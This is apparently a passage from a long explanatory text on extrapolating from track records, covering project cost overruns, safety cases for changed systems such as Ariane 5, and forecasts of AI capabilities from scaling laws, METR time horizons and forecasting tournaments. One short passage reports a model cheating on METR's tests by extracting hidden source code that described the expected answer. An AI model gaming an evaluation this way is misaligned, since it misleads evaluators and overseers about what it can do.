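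Cancelled projects may never appear in a record. Of 128 Norwegian proposals that went through QA1, the government rejected or shelved 71. *Statlige KS-prosjekter som har stoppet opp* (Jordal, Samset and Whist, 2018) repeats a joke that the scheme is most useful when it stops the worst proposals. The cost results can fairly leave out the rejected and shelved proposals, because Parliament never approved budgets for them. But a record that omits projects abandoned during construction can understate overruns. Suppose a builder finishes eight of ten projects at 5% over budget and abandons the other two after their forecast costs have doubled. The average overrun is 5% for the finished projects and 24% for all ten, counting the abandoned two at their last forecasts.

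A builder can also stay within budget by delivering less. *Government IT Projects* (2022) suggests that cutting scope may help such projects finish on time and within budget. This can be good management, but it makes the original estimate look better than it was. Suppose a city budgets $1 billion for a metro line with 20 stations, then opens one with 15 for $950 million. The line is 5% under budget, but the cost per station has risen 27%, from $50 million to about $63 million. Cost per station is a crude measure, since the cost of trains and depots doesn't fall in proportion to the number of stations, but it still shows that the estimate was probably too low.

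Auditors also need to check underspending, since it can come from padded budgets or reduced scope. Ten of the Danish projects had final costs at least 30% below their original budgets.

A high share of projects finishing within budget can hide a large overrun. About 80% of the Danish projects stayed within budget, but the 18 that did not overspent by a total of 4.8 billion kroner, and more than three-quarters of that came from one university building, the Niels Bohr Building in Copenhagen. A few extreme cases can also make an average overstate the typical delay. Norwegian projects finished ten months late on average, but the median delay was two months, and Volden explains that defence projects raised the average.

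In a more extreme example, a utility has finished twenty projects. Nineteen each had a budget of $20 million and cost $19 million. The other had a budget of $1 billion and cost $1.6 billion.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects within budget | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Median project | 5% under budget |
| Average, with each project counted equally | 1.75% under budget |
| Total cost ($1.961bn) against total budget ($1.380bn) | 42% over budget |

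All four results are correct. Managers who want to reassure a board will naturally quote one of the first three, any of which would be reasonable evidence about the next $20 million project. But the fourth is the one that matters for the utility's finances.

None of the four figures is a good forecast for another $1 billion project. The 42% comes almost entirely from one project, and nineteen small ones pull it down from 60%. A standard measure of the information in a weighted average is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. With budgets in millions of dollars as weights, that is 1,380² ÷ (19 × 20² + 1,000²), or about 1.9. The 42% is therefore about as reliable as an average of two projects of equal size.

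Large projects may also tend to overrun by more. Oglend, Osmundsen and Lorentzen found that cost overruns in Norwegian offshore oil and gas projects increased with the size of the investment. An auditor should therefore ask the utility to split its record by size. The board would then see that nineteen small projects each finished 5% under budget, while its only evidence about large projects is a single one that finished 60% over.

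## Safety records carried over to a changed design

Nearly all projects miss their cost estimates by some amount, so every project in a cost record provides information, whereas a safety record is often just a count of runs without a failure. Engineers who want to reuse a railway signalling computer may know only that it has worked for ten years without a dangerous fault. They have to decide what that implies for a new line or for revised software.

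### Proven in use

Engineers call an argument from past operation "proven in use". IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, allows it as one way to comply. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains that makers usually comply by developing an item according to the standard's requirements, and that proven in use is for items whose makers did not follow the standard but which have a long history of operation.

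Cristal Standards (2026), a blog on industrial standards, lists four conditions for relying on a safety record. The operating history must be stable and documented, past use must match the intended use, and the design must not have changed significantly during that period. Failures must also have been recorded, classified and investigated. Otherwise, a clean record might only mean that users did not report problems.

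Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, summarise the standard more strictly, as counting past use only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. In effect, old and new runs must be exchangeable. They think this discards useful evidence. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so experience with a slightly different version should still count for something, though it is hard to work out how much.

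### The rule of three

If a system fails on each run independently with the same probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is called the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, since a system with a higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once.

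Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe the rule of three approximation as very accurate for large n in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons for samples above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has performed an operation 50 times without a particular complication can't rule out a 6% rate of that complication.

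The runs also have to differ from one another. If engineers run a program thirty times on each of 100 inputs, and it always responds to an input in the same way, the 3,000 runs count as only 100 tests, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.1%.

### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Some systems need failure rates far below 0.1%. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. This is not excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

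By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate a failure rate below one per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion for an observer with no prior opinion. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of a further t failure-free hours at t₀/(t₀ + t), which gives even odds that the system will last as long again. Even odds on a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion already observed, which would take 1,000 copies running day and night about 114 years.

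Fixing faults tends to improve reliability more slowly as testing continues, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, leaving rare ones that take a long time to find. In one set of test data from a military-style command and control system, the average time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Each fix also changes the program, and the old record applies to the changed program only if the fix introduced no new fault.

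Developers might instead point to earlier products built by the same method. If ten of them all met the target, the rule of succession gives the next one an 11/12 chance, or 92%, of meeting it too. An 8% chance of missing the target is far too high for an aircraft's critical software, and Littlewood and Strigini thought even this calculation was probably optimistic. It assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and they knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. They asked, for example, whether an automatic landing system is similar to a fly-by-wire system, and how similar.

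Mechanical engineers can often rely on safety margins, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will normally hold nine. Software has no equivalent rule. A program may work for every value up to some limit and fail completely just above it, or fail only on an obscure combination of events.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that better statistics would not solve the problem, because there isn't enough evidence. One response is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry at the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is often feasible.

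### Doubt about whether the record applies

The rule of three says nothing about a system that has changed. Littlewood and Strigini suggested estimating the probability that an assumption is true and including it in the calculation. Suppose a system has 3,000 clean runs, but there is a 10% chance that the record does not apply to the new version, in which case the failure rate would be 5%. The figure to plan on is then

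0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

This is almost six times the original bound, and 0.5 of the 0.59 comes from the doubt about relevance. (The result mixes an upper bound with a best guess, so it is a cautious planning figure and not a 95% bound. Using 1 in 3,000 as a best guess for the old rate would give 0.53%.)

The next table repeats the calculation for records of different lengths.

| Clean runs | Record certainly applies | 1% chance it does not | 10% chance it does not |
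|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.04% | 1.40% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.59% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.51% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.50% |

If there is a 10% chance that the old design's record does not apply to the changed design, making that record a hundred times longer lowers the planning figure only from 0.59% to 0.50%. A longer record cannot reduce this doubt, just as more cases of the old project type cannot reduce the between-type variance in a cost forecast.

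Sixty runs of the new version would help much more. A system that fails 5% of the time has less than a one-in-twenty chance of completing all sixty without a failure. Sixty clean runs would therefore reduce the 10% doubt to about 0.5%, and the planning figure to about 0.13%. But these reductions depend on the guess of 5%. If the changed system would fail only 1% of the time, it would pass all sixty runs more often than not, so passing would be weak evidence that the change was safe.

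### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires an assessor to give a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors can justify so much detail. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Bishop and colleagues with introducing conservative Bayesian inference as an alternative, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The analyst then considers every starting distribution consistent with those beliefs and reports the result from the least favourable one.

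*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to a plant that replaces an old safety system with one its engineers think is better. In the simplest case, the assessor knows the old system's failure probability, p, and has confidence c that the new system is no worse. If the new system is worse, the assessor has set no limit on how much worse, so in the worst case it always fails. Its expected failure probability is then at most 1 − (1 − p)c. If p is 0.1% and c is 90%, that is 10.09%. This is the planning calculation with 100% in place of 5%.

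Testing the new system quickly excludes the most extreme possibilities. With Littlewood and colleagues' formula for independent tests, the worst-case figure falls to 2.7% after one test without a failure, 0.16% after 60 and 0.11% after 600. It never falls below 0.1%, because the assessor claimed only that the new system was no worse than the old.

They also warn that using the assessor's beliefs about the old system as the starting point for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old system fails 0.01% of the time and a 10% chance that it fails half the time. If the assessor applied those beliefs to the new system, sixty clean runs would all but rule out the bad case and leave an expected failure rate of 0.01%. But if the redesign has reduced the possible 50% rate to 1%, the defect is less harmful but also harder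 to detect. Sixty clean runs then no longer rule out the bad case, and the expected rate after them is 0.07%.

Salako and colleagues extended the method to cases where both the old and the new situation have a record. In one example, a company has tested a self-driving car in one city and wants to use it in another. It wants 95% confidence that the car causes no more than one fatal accident per 100 million miles, roughly the American average for human drivers. They assume that accidents happen independently, with a constant probability per mile in each city. The company must also supply several judgements:

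- It is 90% confident that the car achieves a much stricter goal, one fatal accident per 10 billion miles, in each city.
- It is 95% confident that the car is at least as safe in the new city as in the old one.
- It accepts that no car can do better than one fatal accident per million billion miles, because hardware can fail.

Without evidence from another city, the company would need 75.5 million miles in the new city without a fatal accident. According to Salako and colleagues' formula, a clean record of 460 million miles in the old city reduces that requirement to about 17 million. A strict reading of IEC 61508 would exclude the old city's record.

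A much longer record can increase the test driving required. After 10 billion clean miles in the old city, the company would need about 112 million in the new one, more than if it had ignored the old city. This is because its stated beliefs allow for a car that is almost incapable of a fatal accident in the old city but slightly worse than a human driver in the new one. Ten billion clean miles are more likely with such a car than with one that just meets the company's goal, because a car that just meets the goal would average one fatal accident over that distance.

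The result matters because the company's stated beliefs don't rule out such a car, even though hardly anyone would believe in one. To get more credit for its long record, the company has to justify a stronger claim about how safety in one city relates to safety in the other. The method is useful partly because it shows where claims like this are missing, though it can't supply them.

Confidence that a change has not made a system worse also needs evidence. Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar changes reduced reliability in the past. If 10 of 200 comparable software updates did so, it is reasonable to be 95% confident that the next one will not. This is a track record of changes rather than of failure-free operation, much like a builder's record of earlier moves between project types.

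*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) uses evidence from several earlier systems built by the same process to assess how likely a new program is to be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. The paper treats each new program as a random draw from all the programs the process could produce. Someone who is 99% sure that a program is perfect can be 99% sure that it will never fail in service, whether it faces 100 demands or 10,000. To be as confident on the basis of a low failure rate, they would need a rate of about one failure per 10,000 demands for a lifetime of 100 demands, and one per million for a lifetime of 10,000. But assessors can never be certain that an earlier program was perfect, only that it has not failed yet. They must also justify treating the new program as a product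 of the same process, applied to a similar problem.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the cause was software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. One function aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly if they had to stop it in the last few seconds. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function after lift-off, but the engineers left it in, apparently because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

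The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. The original designers had identified seven variables that might cause an error in such conversions. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This value was one of those three, and the reasoning was correct for it on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large to convert.

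The computer treated the error as a hardware fault and shut itself down. The backup unit could not take over because it ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply and broke apart.

No number of further Ariane 4 flights would have revealed the problem, because the value could not reach the limit on Ariane 4's trajectory. Checking only whether the software had changed would also have missed it, because the difference was in how the software would be used.

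In a fairly ordinary test, engineers could have put the real unit on a turntable, fed it simulated acceleration signals for Ariane 5's predicted flight, and run it through the countdown and launch. The board concluded that this would have exposed the failure. Nobody ran the test, mainly because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier did test the unit rigorously against other conditions, some harsher than Ariane 5 required.

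The project had another chance to catch the problem when it simulated complete flights on the ground. Its engineers had planned to include the real unit, but in 1992 they decided to use a software model instead, partly because they considered the unit already fully qualified. The board accepted their technical arguments but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier tests, or use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for the new rocket.

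A review on paper could also have caught the error by comparing the largest value each variable could hold with the values expected on the new trajectory. The board recommended such checks for all the flight software, but acknowledged that these errors are hard to spot in reviews, which cover thousands of possible problems on a project this large. With the simulated flight, nobody needed to suspect the right variable beforehand.

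Ariane's engineers could have run that simulation because they already knew the planned trajectory, but the makers of a self-driving car cannot list everything it will encounter in a new city. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues for introducing such vehicles in stages. Developers limit the early exposure, then expand it as clean operation supports stronger predictions about the next period. This limits the harm if the old record does not apply. However, each stage provides evidence only about the conditions the cars have encountered, so a summer of clean driving would not show whether they are safe on icy roads.

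## Predicting a new AI model's abilities from earlier models

Ariane's engineers could have tested the old software on the new rocket's planned flight, but an AI developer can't test a model it hasn't trained yet. It can only forecast that model's abilities from smaller models or from its predecessor. Some of these forecasts have been very accurate, while others have predicted results years later than they happened.

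### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and would be zero if it always gave the correct continuation a probability of 100%. Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more compute, meaning calculation, on training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this relationship, known as a scaling law, as

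L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and b is a negative number that sets how fast the loss falls. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Apart from c, this is the same formula as Wright's law, with compute in place of the number of units built.

Suppose c is 1.0, b is −0.1 and a small model has a loss of 1.8, which is 0.8 above c. Using 10,000 times the compute would divide that 0.8 by 10,000^0.1, or about 2.5, so the larger model's loss would be 1.32.

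OpenAI fitted the formula to much smaller models and used it to forecast GPT-4's final loss on a set of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after training started, without using any results from the run, and the forecast was very close. This was a large extrapolation, but OpenAI had trained the small models by the same method as GPT-4, so they differed from it in little except size. Most builders who move to a larger project change many things besides size.

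### From loss to a particular ability

Loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, and a particular ability may affect only a few of them. Two models could have the same loss even though one is better at arithmetic and the other at French.

Tests also tend to give credit only for a correct final answer, which can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right, and its errors on different steps are independent. The table shows how its chance of completing the task changes each time its error rate per step halves.

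| Error rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 88% | 53% |

A forecaster who saw only the first two scores on the 50-step task would probably conclude that models couldn't do it, but measuring errors on single steps would have made it possible to predict the remaining scores.

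Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason. They depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. A small model might give the right answer 40% and the most tempting wrong answer 35%, and so choose correctly. A larger model might give them 45% and 50%, and choose wrongly even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the small model did.

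OpenAI also tried to forecast an ability directly. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and the pass rate is how often a model's program works. OpenAI found that, roughly,

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where E is the average over problems and α and k are positive constants. For example, if small models average 1.0 on the left-hand side, their typical pass rate is e^(−1.0), or 37%. With k = 0.1, a thousand times more compute halves that average to 0.50, which corresponds to a pass rate of 61%.

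Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded forecasts of how well it would do on six groups of problems, sorted by difficulty. OpenAI reports that the forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate and that most of the others were nearly as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

The forecasts left out the 15 hardest problems. If small models never solve a problem, their measured pass rate is zero, which has no logarithm, so no trend can be fitted. But these are the problems on which a new ability would show up. When a developer worries that its next model might be able to do something dangerous, the task is often one that no earlier model has managed.

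OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a gamble was wise regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

GPT-4's exam results also show how unevenly a new model can improve on its predecessor. GPT-3.5 scored in about the bottom 10% on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4 in about the top 10%. But both were at the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, and GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on one high-school mathematics competition, below GPT-3.5's 36.

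### Later tests of scaling forecasts

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task scores closely fit a linear scaling law, after suitable transformations, in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. A developer that forecasts a test score from small models therefore has to consider details such as the wording of the questions, even when it has trained every model the same way.

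Forecasts have been more accurate when they allow for more than one pattern of change with scale. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to forecast scores from the earlier results of openly available models. It was tested on 66 tasks. Scores improved steadily with scale on some of them, levelled off on others, and got worse on a few. The network's forecasts of accuracy were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

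These errors are small on average, but the error on the one task that matters could still be large. Much of the accuracy may also come from tasks on which scores barely change. Researchers can test their forecasts thousands of times on open models, but the developer of the world's largest model gets only one result, at a scale with no past cases.

*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts a model's scores using a formula that also accounts for how much text the model receives with a question. The method accurately predicted the scores of two versions of Meta's Llama 2. Both belong to one family, so the result supports forecasts within a family more than forecasts for a new design.

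Another approach is to change the tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) calls for evaluations whose results change predictably with scale. Such tests would help developers plan, but if evaluators kept only the predictable ones, they would make the forecasting record look better without making surprises any less likely.

### Extrapolating METR's time horizons

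Outsiders rarely know how much compute a developer has used, so they usually extrapolate from release dates. The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 software and research tasks that take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks and estimated the rest, then had AI models attempt them. For each model, they fitted the equation

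P(success) = σ((log h − log t) × β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work unattended.

The 80% time horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, a model that completes 50% of one-hour tasks completes 80% of twelve-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

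In a revised version of their paper that adds OpenAI's o3 model, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025 (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3.

We can test the trend on a later model. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and METR (2026) re-estimated its horizon at 60 minutes using an updated set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, and in March 2026 METR reported its horizon as about 12 hours. The table shows the horizon that different doubling times would have predicted for Opus 4.6, starting from 60 minutes.

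| Doubling time | Data behind it | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | 3.2 hours |
| 143 days | Models from 2024 only | 5.4 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, fitted in January 2026 | 14.8 hours |

The long-run trend predicted about a quarter of the measured horizon. Its confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.2 hours was also far too low, because it covers uncertainty about the old trend but not the possibility that the trend would change. The trend would have reached 12 hours in March 2027, 13 months late.

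The miss was partly foreseeable, since Kwa and colleagues had noticed that o3 was above the trend and suggested that progress might have sped up since 2024. Their figure for 2024 models would have given a better forecast, though still less than half the measured horizon. The 89-day figure comes closest, but METR fitted it to models released during most of the forecast period, so it does not count as a prediction of that period.

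METR published its 89-day doubling time a week before Opus 4.6 came out. Starting from the 320 minutes METR had measured for Claude Opus 4.5, that rate gives 9.4 hours for Opus 4.6, while a 207-day doubling time gives 6.8 hours. Extrapolating the recent trend over ten weeks was reasonably accurate, unlike extrapolating a six-year trend over a year.

### How much of the change came from the test

METR changed its method between the forecast and the result. In January 2026 it enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. Time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions made the trend steeper, shortening the estimated doubling time for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89. In March METR also corrected a modelling error, which lowered the estimates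 for recent models by up to 20%.

These revisions are too small to explain a fourfold miss. The measurements are also imprecise, and METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. But even if the true time horizon for Opus 4.6 were six hours, it would be nearly twice the long-run forecast. Kwa and colleagues also point out that because all models are tested on the same tasks, errors tend to affect them in the same direction, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

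Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was about 196 days with either set of tasks. That regularity is the best argument for extrapolating the trend. It held through six years of changes in how developers build and train models. Kwa and colleagues also found similar trends on tidier and messier tasks, although models scored lower on the messier ones.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between two and 30 minutes. If difficulty rises unusually slowly or quickly with task length in that range, growth in models' time horizons could speed up or stall there even while their underlying ability improved at a constant rate.

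The tasks have also become too easy for the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged set nearly saturated, and only five of its 31 longest tasks had completion times from people who had done them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects the trend forward, follows METR in leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. Leaving out unreliable measurements is sensible, but it may bias the trend downwards, because a model near the limit stays in the data only if its measured horizon comes out low.

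A new model can also make a test unreliable by behaving differently from earlier ones. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. Evaluators therefore have to check that an unchanged test still works on a new model.

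### The trend at the end of 2026

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

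One explanation is that developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easier when a computer can check them. METR's older tasks all had automatic scoring. A record on those tasks may therefore support forecasts for a narrower class of tasks than "software and research", and it may be little help in predicting how well a model chooses what to research.

Extrapolation also assumes that the causes of past progress will stay equally strong. AI systems now do some of the research that produces new models, which could make progress faster than the old trend. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. The acceleration is much less clear from public models alone. METR's *Independent Assessment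 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

Uncertainty about the growth rate compounds quickly in an exponential forecast. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. At twice that pace it grows 64-fold, and the range of 1.3 to three times that pace gives growth of 15-fold to 512-fold. These numbers are only illustrative, because METR did not estimate its figure from time horizons.

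In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, however, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's staff use its models. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that the models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, and employees may give a better model harder work, which would lower its success rate. Still, real use is better evidence about real research than test tasks are, and Kwa and colleagues had warned that their trend might not hold for such work.

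Both findings can be right, because test scores could accelerate while useful work lags behind. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether to predict test scores or useful work before choosing a trend.

### A high score on one test and a low one on the next

The ARC-AGI tests show that scores on one kind of problem may be a poor guide to scores on another. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. 9to5Google reported in February 2026 that the best score had reached 84.6%. In March the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3. This version puts the solver in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. The foundation reported that the leading models' best score at release was 0.50%, although people could solve every environment.

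Anyone who treated the two tests as exchangeable would have expected a high score on the second. More results from ARC-AGI-2 would not have corrected that forecast.

The low score was also a poor guide to the following months. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. With a harness that used OpenAI's method of managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9%. A forecaster who assumed the wrong harness could therefore have been off by 37 points.

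Kwa and colleagues note that scores on new tests start low partly because designers often choose tasks for being ones that current models fail. The first score therefore reflects that choice as well as the models' general ability, so forecasters should not extrapolate from it.

The same caution applies to GDPx, a test of professional work in eleven fields. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced the test in November and reported a best score of 12%. In the results by model in Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first and GPT-6 Astra third, with 9.6%, but Astra ranks first without the three fields in which safety filters blocked some answers. Every model scored zero on law. The results are good evidence that success on software tests does not carry over fully to other professional work, but weak evidence about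 how long the gap will last.

### Forecasters' records on AI

If trends sometimes break, experienced forecasters might know when to depart from them. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records, mostly on questions about politics and economics. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes that record as one of short-term accuracy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been settled so far.

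Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters did worse. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
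| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so it is fairer to count them as one large miss than as four. Had the results been independent, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'.

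Both groups were too optimistic about clean energy, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their low forecasts for AI. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The superforecasters' skill seems to have depended partly on knowing how fast things usually change in a field, and AI changed faster than most fields they had practised on.

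Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions involved slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favour such rules.

A later survey had better results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. The starting scores below include o3's results, though some respondents worked from older scores.

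| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |

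The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, but the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low and the revenue forecast was about half the actual figure. Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", and OpenAI did so. These forecasters looked only a year ahead, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were unlikely to underestimate progress as badly as the 2022 group had. Within the survey, however, people who expected very rapid progress were no more accurate than the rest.

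Experts have continued to underestimate some results. In late 2025, the median member of another panel expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test had only 15 problems, however, so the apparent miss of almost five years depended on a model solving five of them. A reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three.

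In spring 2026 the same panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress that the forecasters expected over eight months had come within those three weeks.

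Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone have been less stable than forecasts of scores. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, partly because GPT-5 was disappointing. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) then described several new models in a row as better than expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because METR had changed its set of tasks.

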